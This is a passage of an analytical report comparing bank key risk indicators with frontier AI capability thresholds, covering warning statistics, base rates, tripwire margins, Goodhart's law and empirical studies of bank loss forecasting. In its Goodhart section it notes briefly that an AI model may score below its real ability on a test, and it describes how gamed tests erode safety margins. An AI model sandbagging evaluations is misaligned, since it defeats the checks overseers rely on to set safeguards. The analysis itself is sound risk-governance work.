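# Can risk indicators for dangerous AI capabilities predict incidents? Evidence from banking and from frontier AI

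## What risk indicators are and what they are expected to do

A risk indicator is a measurement that an organisation tracks because it thinks the measurement rises or falls with the chance of a loss or accident. Banks have used risk indicators for more than twenty years to watch for fraud, error and system failure. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted a very similar practice. They test new models for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards, or a halt, if the results pass a preset level. Both banks and AI companies hope the indicator will change before harm occurs.

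Banks use these measurements to manage operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. For example, a bank suffers an operational loss when a clerk types an extra zero into a payment and the money is not recovered, or when a software update locks customers out of their accounts and the bank has to pay compensation. Bank supervisors have had international principles for this kind of risk since 2003, and the current version is the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). Also in 2003, a trade association and a consultancy started a shared library of indicators. By 2010 it held more than 2,500 for banking alone, according to the Institute of Operational Risk's practitioners' guide, *Key Risk Indicators* (2010).

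### One bank indicator, worked through

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurement that a firm tracks because it thinks the number changes with the risk of a particular loss or incident. One example is the number of cancelled trades. Traders cancel or amend trades every day for ordinary reasons, such as a mistyped price or a client's change of mind, but a trader may also do so to hide a losing bet. Rogue traders often cover an unauthorised position with fake trades so that the bank seems to have no exposure, according to the Risk.net article *The Rogue's Path*. A fake trade has no real counterparty, so when the bank's confirmation staff contact the other side to check the details, nobody there will recognise it. That gives the trader an incentive to cancel or amend the trade first and book a new one, which can raise the number of cancellations while the losses are still hidden.

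FMSB's *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), a draft statement of good practice from an industry standards body for wholesale markets, lists cancelled and amended trades among the things to check after a trade. FMSB recommends that firms compute such figures for each trader where they can, and read them alongside other signals, such as a trader who avoids mandatory holidays.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank counts cancelled and amended trades for a year and finds that each trader on one desk normally has 10 to 20 a month. The Institute of Operational Risk recommends collecting at least six months of data, and preferably twelve, before setting a threshold, which is the value of an indicator at which a stated response is due. The bank then divides the scale into coloured bands. Up to 20 a month is green and requires no action. From 21 to 35 is amber, and a manager must look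 at the trades and decide whether to act soon. Above 35 is red, and management must act at once.

The colours are useful only with an escalation trigger, a rule that a breach must be reported to named people who must decide or act. The Institute gives the example of open customer complaints at a firm that usually has between 50 and 100 a month. At 100, local managers hear of it and must respond. At 120 the division's management hears too, and at 150 so does general management. For cancelled trades, the bank might send an amber reading to the desk's supervisor and a red one to a risk department outside the desk, with instructions to ring the counterparties. The bank must also decide whether to escalate after one breach or only if the count stays high for a second month. Waiting reduces false alarms, but it gives a dishonest trader another month before the breach is reported.

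Even sensible bands can miss a worsening trend. For example, a trader's monthly count can rise from 8 to 12, 16 and then 20 without leaving green. The Institute therefore suggests extra thresholds for the trend, and others to detect when managers let a figure climb almost to the limit and then push it back down. Bands that are too tight produce so many false alerts that staff stop reading them, while bands that are too loose alert the bank late.

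The indicator can also stop working in two ways while the risk stays the same. One is threshold drift, a change over time in where a threshold lies or how people measure or read it, so that the same risk no longer triggers it. This happens if a bank raises the amber threshold from 21 to 30 after a busy quarter, or quietly stops counting same-day amendments. The Institute instead expects thresholds to tighten as a firm gets better at managing risk. The other is gaming, or changing the indicator's value without changing the risk it stands for. A trader who knows about the count can spread the cancellations over a colleague's book. The Institute cites Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes.

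Banks also use key control indicators (KCIs) to measure how well their safeguards are working. One example is the share of trades that confirmation staff have checked with the counterparty within a day. The same measurement can be a KCI for one team and a KRI for another. In the Institute's example, the number of unconfirmed trades is a KCI for the confirmation team, whose job is to confirm them, and a KRI for the settlement team, which handles the trades next, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail.

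Managers mostly want leading indicators, which change before an event, rather than lagging indicators, which change after it. This label also depends on the event in question. For example, cancelled trades may come before the discovery of a loss, but they come after the fraud has begun. The Institute warns that truly leading indicators are rare, and that any figure is somewhat old by the time someone has collected and checked it.

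### Capability thresholds in AI

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In December 2025, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a policy, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires new safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. To test whether a model has reached a threshold, developers give it expert-level questions and practical tasks, and sometimes run trials that measure how much it helps novices.

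California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

Developers could have tied their promises to other quantities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, so the Forum regards it as a first filter at best. A risk threshold is a ceiling on the estimated probability and size of a harm. It comes closest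 to what people care about, and aviation regulators use such ceilings, but AI developers lack the long record of failures that aviation regulators can estimate from. With an outcome-based threshold, the developer starts from a catastrophe it wants to avoid, writes out scenarios that lead to it, and tests whether the model would uniquely enable one of them.

Capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to it than computing power is. The Forum calls them an "effective compromise" but concedes that they can miss how people will use a system after release.

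The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two steps that most frameworks share. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer added no safeguards. Once a model passes it, the developer applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether the model can be released or trained further with safeguards in place.

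That second judgement needs a baseline, and there is no agreement on which to use. A developer can compare the danger with the level at a fixed date, such as 2023, or with what other models and tools already make possible. A fixed date gives consistency but puts a careful developer at a disadvantage if others are less strict. The second baseline moves as other models and tools change, so many models can each add a little danger without crossing a threshold while the total keeps growing. The Forum calls this "risk creep", and it is a form of threshold drift that a developer can write into its policy from the start.

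### Carrying the bank terms over

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) explicitly applies the terms key risk indicator (KRI) and key control indicator (KCI) to AI. Under the framework, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk it commits not to exceed, preferably stated as the annual probability of a given amount of damage. The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of KRI and KCI thresholds. If the model reaches a KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the paired KCI threshold. If they cannot, development stops until they can.

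The three quantities depend on one another. Write *T* for the tolerance, *k* for the model's score on the KRI, *c* for the safeguards' score on the KCI, and *R(k, c)* for the risk that remains. The developer needs

*R(k, c) ≤ T*.

*R* rises as the model becomes more capable and falls as the safeguards improve, so once the developer has fixed *T* and *k*, there is a lowest acceptable value of *c*. More generally, fixing any two of *T*, *k* and *c* determines the third. Campos and colleagues add that in practice developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so the model's capability is the main thing they can adjust.

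Campos and colleagues give an example, which they label fictional, using Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The hard part is *R*. To turn a test score into a probability of damage, they propose breaking each route to harm into steps and asking experts for estimates. For instance, experts might say which hacking task a model would have to master to make a criminal group ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. That task would then have a stated connection to the risk, which an ordinary benchmark lacks. They acknowledge that such links remain difficult to establish.

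| In a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| KRI: cancelled trades per trader | Capability test: share of hacking tasks solved |
| KCI: share of trades confirmed on time | Safeguard test: how often users get past the model's refusals |
| Risk appetite: how much risk the bank is willing to run | Risk tolerance: how much risk the developer commits not to exceed |
| Loss data: what past failures cost the bank | Incident data: what past failures did, and to whom |

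The first two rows match well, but the third differs in who bears the risk. A bank sets its risk appetite mainly by considering its own losses, whereas an AI developer's risk tolerance concerns harm to other people. Campos and colleagues would therefore prefer regulators to set that tolerance, as the US aviation regulator does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

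AI is furthest behind in the fourth row. An AI incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted on real systems or people without permission. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Developers have only a short history of incidents and near misses to learn from, and none of the catastrophes that their thresholds are meant to prevent has happened.

Indicators also differ in whether they measure behaviour or capability, which affects what they could predict. A count of cancelled trades is a behavioural indicator because it records what people have been doing. The equivalent at an AI developer is a record of what models or their users have been doing, such as an alert from a monitoring system. A benchmark score is a capability indicator because it shows what a model can do. Banks have similar indicators. For example, the Institute of Operational Risk's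 sample indicators include the number of staff with unnecessary access to confidential research, whether or not anyone has misused it. Such an indicator can stay red for years without a loss, because a loss occurs only if someone uses the access. A behavioural indicator moves only after a person or model has begun to act, so it is more specific but leaves less time to respond.

Frontier frameworks rely heavily on capability indicators. Campos and colleagues propose adding external key risk indicators, which track changes outside the company, such as growing criminal use of language models or new tools that make existing models more powerful. They also suggest that developers could search usage logs for real incidents after release, and tighten safeguards if the number of incidents passes a threshold.

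### Three claims for indicators

Between them, defenders of risk indicators make three claims. The evidence on each must be assessed separately, because a finding that refutes one may not refute the others.

The strongest claim made for risk indicators is that they forecast incidents. Many boards now ask their managers for a list of leading KRIs, and the textbook chapter *Key Risk Indicators* links this to a need for "predictability and control". The Institute of Operational Risk writes that most managers want to "predict problems far enough in advance to prevent or eliminate them". But the institute itself thinks single indicators are of little use for full prediction, and sees more promise in composites of several. Testing the claim requires records of both warnings and incidents. These records can be used to calculate the hit rate (the share of incidents that the indicator flagged beforehand),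 precision (the share of flags that were followed by an incident) and lead time (the time between the flag and the incident).

Other practitioners reject prediction as a goal. "We are not trying to predict loss events," said a speaker in a *Sponsored webinar* on Risk.net. On this view, an indicator is meant to prompt preparations in time. A driver can refuel when the gauge nears empty without predicting where the car would stop. The Frontier Model Forum defends AI thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that if-then rules keep developers from building expensive safeguards too early or starting too late. Campos and colleagues also want most of the work done before the final training run, because strong protection against model theft takes a long time to build.

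This more modest claim can still be wrong. It holds only if the dangerous ability shows up in the test before it shows up in the world, and if the safeguards are ready in the interval. The Risk.net article *Six steps for preventive KRIs* suggests checking what colour the indicator was before an incident. If it was green, the indicator may be irrelevant or its threshold badly placed. If it was red, the question is why nobody acted. In the best case, a red reading leads to action and no incident follows, but in the records this can look exactly like a false alarm.

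The third claim is that indicators make firms more disciplined and accountable, even if they neither forecast incidents nor give firms more time to respond. Setting a threshold requires someone to decide how much risk is too much before a deadline or a profitable quarter creates pressure, and someone has to answer for a breach. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety may become "more ad hoc". For banks, the Institute of Operational Risk writes in the introduction to a later edition of its guide that KRIs can show a board whether the firm is operating within its risk appetite. The ERM Initiative at North Carolina State University, in a paper on developing KRIs, expects good ones to make boards and managers more aware of risk.

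The evidence for or against this claim is in case files and minutes, which can show whether the warning reached the person named in the rule, whether that person acted, and whether the threshold had changed a year later. Correlations with losses are little help in testing it. The claim is also the most exposed to Goodhart's law, because a manager who is held accountable for an indicator has a reason to improve the number even if the risk stays the same.

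## Theory: what it takes to predict a rare event

Weather services grade their warnings by sorting each forecast into a two-by-two table, according to whether they issued a warning and whether the event occurred. The same table can be used to grade warnings about a trading desk or an AI model.

Suppose a bank watches 50 trading desks for 20 months (the numbers are invented). That makes 1,000 unit-months, where a unit-month is one unit, here a desk, watched for one month. An incident follows 10 of them. The bank's indicator is red in 8 of those 10 unit-months and in 99 of the other 990.

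| | Incident followed | No incident followed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | *a* = 8 hits | *b* = 99 false alarms |
| No flag | *c* = 2 misses | *d* = 891 |

The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* has formulas for the usual measures:

- Hit rate = *a* / (*a* + *c*) = 8/10 = 80%
- False-alarm rate = *b* / (*b* + *d*) = 99/990 = 10%
- Precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 8/107 = 7.5%

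The glossary lists one minus precision as the "false alarm ratio", *b* / (*a* + *b*), which is 92.5% here. This ratio is easily confused with the false-alarm rate, which is 10%. Someone selling the indicator could quote the 10% and a critic the 92.5%, and they would seem to contradict each other even though both figures are correct.

Lead time is the average gap between flag and incident, counting only the hits. If the bank's eight hits came 24, 20, 17, 14, 11, 8, 4 and 2 days ahead, the lead time is 12.5 days. But if the bank needs a week to respond, two of those flags came too late, so it could have stopped 60% of the incidents, not 80%.

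Accuracy is a poor measure of an indicator when incidents are rare. This indicator is right in 899 of 1,000 unit-months, but a broken one that never turned red would be right in 990.

### Why rare incidents make precision low

Precision depends on the base rate, which is how common incidents are to begin with. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *r* for the base rate. Then

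precision = *hr* / (*hr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

With *r* at 1%, the formula gives the 7.5% precision above. If incidents become ten times rarer and the indicator stays the same, 10,000 unit-months contain 10 incidents. The indicator catches 8 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so precision falls to about 0.8%. Catching all 10 would raise it only to about 1%. To get back to 7.5%, the bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1%.

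*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this argument to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion can flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to have stopped checking them at that rate.

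An indicator with low precision can still be useful. In the bank's example, a red month is about 33 times as likely as a green one to precede an incident (7.5% against 0.22%). That difference is enough to justify phoning a few counterparties, but not suspending a trader. Public warning systems also operate with many false alarms. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on warning accuracy, reports that 76% of American tornado warnings in 2003 were not followed by a tornado that forecasters could verify.

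### How prevention hides success

The example so far assumes that nobody acts on the flags. Suppose now that each flag triggers a safeguard that takes a week to become effective and then works. The safeguards stop the six incidents that were flagged early enough. The record now contains four incidents, two of which were flagged, and 107 flags, two of which were followed by an incident. The measured hit rate has dropped from 80% to 50% and precision from 7.5% to 1.9%. Another bank with a much worse indicator and safeguards that do nothing could have the same record.

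Hospitals have this problem with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a "victim of its own success" and gives the example of one that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's pressure holds. A later audit counts the warning as a mistake.

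Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how treating flagged patients affects a model's measured performance in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They took a published hospital model, assumed that clinicians had treated more of the patients it flagged, and changed some of those patients' outcomes from bad to good. The model's measured performance fell significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, although its predictions did not change.

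Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a rule that denies an expensive form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Those patients then die, which makes the prediction look excellent. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a drop in a model's measured performance after it goes into use may be a sign that it is helping.

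Safeguards that act only on flagged units don't change the incident rate among unflagged units, which stays at 2 in 893 in the bank's case. Ansari and colleagues show that the other figures can be corrected by adding back the incidents that the safeguards prevented, though that number is hard to determine. The bank's safeguards prevented six, so the corrected rate among flagged units is (2 + 6)/107, which is the original 7.5%.

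Near misses are the easiest evidence to collect. If a supervisor calls the counterparty about a flagged trade and nobody there has heard of it, the flag was correct even though no loss followed, whereas a mistyped price would make it a false alarm. A bank that records the cause of every flag can identify most of the correct ones that its loss records miss. Someone still has to judge whether a fake trade would have led to a loss, and the staff who run the indicator have an interest in saying yes.

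Comparison units give stronger evidence. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospital units or teams to use a model or not. The bank could log flags on half its desks without acting on them, and compare losses between the two halves. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) also favours comparing outcome rates between groups, because accuracy alone cannot show that an alert reduces bad outcomes. But the small number of incidents is a serious obstacle. With 500 unit-months in each half, the bank should expect five incidents where it only logs flags and two where it acts on them. If the safeguards were useless, seven incidents would still split at least that favourably about 23% of the time.

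Withholding a warning may also be unethical, as Ansari and colleagues point out for patients. Staggered thresholds are a milder alternative. The bank could set the limit at 21 cancelled trades on some desks and 28 on others, then compare desks that had 25, since only those with the lower limit would have received a response. Or it could lower the limit for one group of desks at a time and see whether losses fall after each change. Either method needs many similar units. A bank with 50 desks might have enough, but an AI developer with a handful of major models probably would not.

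### How little an empty record proves

AI developers have no incidents of the worst harms to count. Suppose a developer has released 30 models without a serious incident, and each release carried the same independent risk *p*. The chance of 30 clean releases is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which drops below 5% only when *p* is above 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, the clean record is compatible with an incident in roughly one release out of ten.

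Medical researchers use a shortcut for this called the "rule of three". If none of *n* patients has a bad reaction, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/*n*. For 30 releases without an incident, the rule gives a limit of 10%, slightly above the exact figure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30, so 30 releases is just below that range. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 releases without an incident.

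The upper limit on the incident rate depends on the chosen confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on small medical trials, recommends a formula that works at different levels. After 30 releases without an incident, the limit is about 5% at 80% confidence and about 14% at 99%.

The calculation assumes that any incident would have been noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. If a developer detects only half of its incidents, the limit doubles to 19%. The calculation also assumes that every release is equally risky, but a developer whose models grow more capable each year has little reason to think that the next release is as safe as the first.

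A record with no incidents is even weaker evidence about the indicator. Suppose 5 of the 30 releases had red readings and none of the five led to an incident. At the same 95% confidence, the indicator's precision could be anywhere from zero to 45%.

### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold catches more incidents but raises more false alarms. At the extreme, an indicator that is always red misses no incidents but gives a false alarm whenever none is coming. The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed incident is compared with a false alarm.

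Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use Aesop's fable to explain the standard rule for when to respond to a warning. If *C* is the cost of responding and *L* is the loss if the event happens and nobody has responded, responding is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above *C*/*L*. They put the cost of six villagers running up a hill for an hour at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and the villagers should keep responding even if as many as nine cries in ten are false.

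The table below shows three thresholds the bank could use for the same 1,000 unit-months. The middle row is the indicator described earlier. The last three columns show the total cost, counting each response as 1 and assuming that a response always stops the incident.

| Flag when cancelled trades exceed | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Cost if a miss costs 20 | If it costs 50 | If it costs 500 |
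|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 297 | 2.9% | 326 | 356 | 806 |
| 27 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7.5% | 147 | 207 | 1,107 |
| 35 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20% | 125 | 275 | 2,525 |

Each of the three thresholds is best at one of the weights given to a miss relative to a response. The choice between them depends on the precision of the extra flags. Lowering the threshold from 35 to 27 adds 82 flags and catches three more incidents, which is worthwhile if a miss is worse than about 27 responses. Lowering it from 27 to 20 adds 199 flags and catches one more incident, so a miss has to be worse than 199 responses. Both figures go up if the safeguard sometimes fails.

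For a catastrophe, *L* is so large that the rule gives a very low threshold, even with very poor precision. But an AI developer that counts only its own losses, and not the harm to other people, will set the threshold too high.

The rule is more complicated when people may ignore warnings. Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, the chance that people act on a warning, which falls as false alarms increase. In their simplest version, the best probability threshold for a warning rises from near zero to 58% when responding costs very little compared with the loss from the event. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather. But raising the threshold helps little when confident forecasts are rare and users have very little tolerance for false alarms.

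Researchers disagree about how much false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. *False alarms and close calls* questions whether they do. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* links a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio to a 12% to 29% increase in expected deaths. It also suggests that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, because the two effects roughly cancel out. That study concerns the public, who can ignore a siren, whereas a bank or an AI developer can require named staff to respond. This should slow any decline in their responsiveness, though it may not stop it.

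### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Everything above treats the indicator as a fixed instrument. Once people are rewarded or punished for its value, its hit rate can change.

The economist Charles Goodhart saw this happen at the Bank of England. In his memoir *Whither Now?* he recalls estimating, around 1970, a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the work as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending and relying on interest rates instead. Without the limits, banks competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by redepositing what they borrowed. Within a couple of years, the relationship broke down for broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch, although it held up for narrow money.

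Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad, where the measure that broke down worst was usually the one the central bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he generalized this into what is now called Goodhart's law: a regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He adds that the authorities themselves like to show that they have met a target, and may ignore manipulation of it.

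The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related law in the same decade. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Distorting the activity is a separate harm from corrupting the indicator. For example, if a bank rewards its confirmation staff for the share of trades they check within a day, they may check the easy trades quickly and leave the odd ones, which are the most likely to be fake.

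*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can diverge from its goal. These failures require different remedies.

**Selection on noise** can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. A measured score is the true value plus some error, so choosing the best score tends to favor versions whose errors made them look better. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest danger score. If true differences and measurement error are equally large, and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 10 points below average is probably only about 5 points below. Testing the chosen version again gives a fairer figure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on how often very large errors occur. If they are common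 enough, optimizing the measure further can worsen the true outcome instead of just wasting effort.

**A broken causal link** occurs when someone changes the indicator without changing the cause of the risk. For example, a manager who wants fewer cancelled trades might require a form for every cancellation. The count falls because honest traders become more careful, but a trader with a hidden position finds another way to hide it. Although the manager meant well, the old threshold no longer indicates risk. The remedy is to work out why the indicator moved with the risk before trying to change the indicator, and to reset the threshold after any change in procedure.

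**Deliberate manipulation** requires someone who knows the rule and gains by evading it. If four of the eight traders the indicator would have caught learn to stay under the limit, the hit rate falls from 80% to 40%. The 99 false alarms remain, because honest traders have no reason to hide. Some banks have understated their risk measures, and an AI model may score below its real ability on a test.

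*Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) models what happens when borrowers can manipulate the data a lender uses to predict repayment. The lender learns from earlier, unmanipulated data how some figure, such as a firm's ratio of assets to debt, predicts repayment. It then announces its formula, and new borrowers can inflate the figure at a cost. Borrowers with the weakest figures gain the most from this, because a small improvement lowers their interest rate by more. The formula therefore overestimates repayment, unless the figure never predicted it. If every borrower inflates the figure by the same amount, the lender can subtract that amount and predict as well as before, but uneven inflation makes predictions lastingly worse because the lender cannot tell whose figure to correct.

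### When a tripwire is enough

A tripwire, such as a promise to strengthen security once a model solves a certain share of hacking tasks, triggers a response without predicting an incident. Low precision wastes resources but doesn't defeat this purpose. If the burden of responding is small compared with the possible harm, the developer can accept that most of its precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

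The tripwire still has to lie far enough below the danger point, the level at which the model could actually do the harm. Suppose that danger begins when a model solves 80% of the tasks, and that scores rise by 2 points a month. The developer tests every 3 months and needs 6 months to build the safeguards, so a model can gain 18 points between the last green reading and the day they are ready. If the test can also read 4 points too low, the threshold must be no higher than

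80 − 4 − 2 × (3 + 6) = 58%.

If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the limit drops to 40%. Progress may also jump when a new model is well ahead of the last one. The developer then has to leave room for the largest jump it might see between two tests, or test more often during training.

Setting a tripwire doesn't require a record of past incidents, but it does require knowing roughly where the danger point is and how quickly models are approaching it. Both are forecasts of a kind, about capability rather than harm. An error in either can remove the safety margin, as can a test that reads too low because someone has gamed it. If a model causes serious harm after a green reading, or a red reading leaves too little time to finish the safeguards, that is evidence that the tripwire was in the wrong place. A response that turns out to be unneeded is not evidence of this.

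## Statistical studies: whether bank indicators forecast losses

Very few published studies have tested whether banks' risk indicators forecast losses. Most researchers have instead tested whether losses can be forecast from data that are easier to obtain, such as a bank's past losses, size or growth rate.

### Thirty Korean indicators

Kim and Won (2011), in *Supervising Operational Risks*, tested actual KRIs against later losses. They had unusually good access to data because Won led an examination team at South Korea's banking supervisor. In 2010 the supervisor surveyed 18 banks and found that they tracked an average of 193 KRIs each and defined them differently. Kim and Won chose 30, gave each a single definition and collected monthly figures from six large banks for January 2007 to June 2010. One bank's records had gaps, which left 6,299 observations.

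Thirteen of the 30 indicators concern fraud and ten concern errors in processing. One indicator counts withdrawals above 100 million won (roughly $100,000) in which staff let a regular customer skip the usual identity checks, which a dishonest employee could exploit. Another counts currency trades that staff cancelled and rebooked on the same day, for the same customer and amount but at a different rate. The list also includes the number of employees on sick leave. A few indicators are closer to losses than to warnings, such as the number of times a bank compensated customers for card fraud.

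To combine the indicators, Kim and Won first adjusted most of them for the bank's size, for example by dividing by total deposits. They then pooled the readings from all banks and months and rated each one from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). In the version that worked best, a reading more than one standard deviation above the average scored 5, and one between half and one standard deviation above it scored 4. A bank's index is the simple average of its 30 ratings, and the industry index is the average across banks.

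Kim and Won compared the industry index with the number of losses above 10 million won (roughly $10,000) at the six banks. The correlation was small within the same month and highest, at 0.53, with losses six months later. In a regression, the index accounted for 35% of the variation in the number of losses six months later (adjusted R-squared). A rise of 0.1 in the index went with about two more losses a month, compared with a total of about 16 a month at the six banks between 2004 and 2009.

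The 0.53 and the 35% are inconsistent. In a regression with one predictor, R-squared is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.53 gives an R-squared of 0.28. Adjusting for sample size should lower it to about 0.26. Kim and Won do not explain the difference.

The small sample is a more serious problem. The study has thousands of indicator readings but only 42 months of industry losses, and a six-month lead leaves 36 pairs to compare. Even if the months were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from 0.24 to 0.73.

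The months are also not independent. Kim and Won report that both series appear to contain a unit root, meaning that they wander instead of returning to a fixed level. Two wandering series can correlate strongly by chance, because each has only a few separate ups and downs. If 80% of each month's deviation carried over into the next month in both series, the 36 pairs would be worth only about 8 independent ones, and the confidence interval would include zero. To address this, Kim and Won treat the two series as cointegrated, meaning that they share a long-run trend, and a model built on that assumption gave a similar result. But the data cover only one financial crisis, and so only one episode in which the index and the losses could move together.

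Kim and Won also made several choices with hindsight. They highlighted the lead time at which the correlation was greatest. They set the rating bands on data from the whole period, so a bank's score for January 2008 depends partly on readings from 2010, and no supervisor could have calculated it at the time. They used losses from 2004 to 2009 to decide how many indicators to assign to each type of risk, and those losses overlap with the ones they were trying to forecast. They did not run a stricter test, in which they would have made all these choices using the first two years of data and then forecast the rest.

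Finally, the study covers only the number of losses across the industry. It does not test whether the index forecasts the amount of money lost, or whether one bank's index forecasts that bank's losses. It sets no threshold, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or precision. Kim and Won write that "it may be too early to judge the usefulness" of the index. Their result justifies a larger test but is weak evidence that KRIs forecast losses.

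### Past losses as a forecast

American researchers have had much more data, but on losses rather than KRIs. Curti and Migueis (2016), in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses*, used confidential reports that 31 large banks had filed with the Federal Reserve, where both authors worked. To forecast very bad years as well as average ones, they used quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the outcomes instead of their average. They chose the 95th percentile, the annual loss that a bank should exceed in only one year out of 20.

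The best predictor was the average number of losses above $100,000 that a bank had per year in the past. One more such loss per year was associated with about $1.9 million more in expected annual losses and about $4.6 million more at the 95th percentile, though the 95th-percentile estimate is less certain (p = 0.06). Both estimates control for the bank's equity and debt, recessions and the Federal Reserve's rating of its risk management. The average size of past losses and their total value did not predict future losses once the model included the other factors. The Federal Reserve's ratings did not either, with one exception, and Curti and Migueis suggest that the ratings may be backward-looking.

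*The information value of past losses in operational risk*, the later journal version by Curti and Migueis, covers 38 banks and 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 between 2000 and 2017. It forecasts each bank's total losses in the next quarter. A 1% increase in the number of losses over the past year was associated with a 0.85% increase in expected losses, compared with 0.39% for a 1% increase in their average size. The number of past losses helped predict every type of loss, from fraud to system failure. It helped least with damage to buildings and equipment, which depends more on the weather than on how well a bank is run.

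Curti and Migueis also compared past losses with two measures designed to assess risk management. One is an academic index of the strength of a bank's risk management function. The other is the number of operational risk problems that Federal Reserve examiners had found and the bank had not yet fixed. The table shows the adjusted R-squared of each model. The two columns use different samples, and every model includes bank size and other basic controls.

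| Added to the basic model | Test of the risk management index | Test of examiners' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.712 | 0.701 |
| The designed measure | 0.716 | 0.705 |
| Number and average size of past losses | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| Both | 0.785 | 0.798 |

The designed measures add almost nothing to loss forecasts on their own. Examiners' findings become a statistically significant predictor once the model also includes past losses, but they improve the forecasts only very slightly.

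This result favours a lagging measure, past losses, over measures intended to look ahead. A likely reason is that a designed indicator covers only the weaknesses someone thought to measure, while any weakness can cause a loss. Curti and Migueis think that past losses reflect things hard to quantify, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its attitude to risk. These change slowly, so a bank that made many mistakes last year will probably make many this year, which makes its past losses a leading indicator of new ones.

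Past losses predict which banks are risky better than they predict when a bank will become riskier. Curti and Migueis gave each bank and each quarter its own baseline in their model, which explained 78.0% of the variation without past losses and 79.7% with them. The number of past losses remained a significant predictor, but their average size did not.

Neither of the designed measures was a KRI, so these studies do not show that past losses predict future losses better than cancelled trades or unconfirmed payments do. They do set a standard for KRIs. A bank already knows how many losses it had last year, so a KRI is useful for forecasting only if it makes the forecast more accurate than that number alone would. Kim and Won did not check whether their index met this standard.

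Banks can also game a count of losses. In the 2016 paper, Curti and Migueis warn that if regulators based capital requirements on the number of losses, banks would have a reason to merge several losses into one, or split one into several, depending on which lowered the requirement. The method also needs many small losses with the same causes as the large ones. The average bank in the 2016 study had 240 losses a year above $100,000 each. An AI developer that wanted to copy the method would have to count minor incidents and would need some reason to think they come from the same weaknesses as a catastrophe.

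### Slower traits: age, growth and complexity

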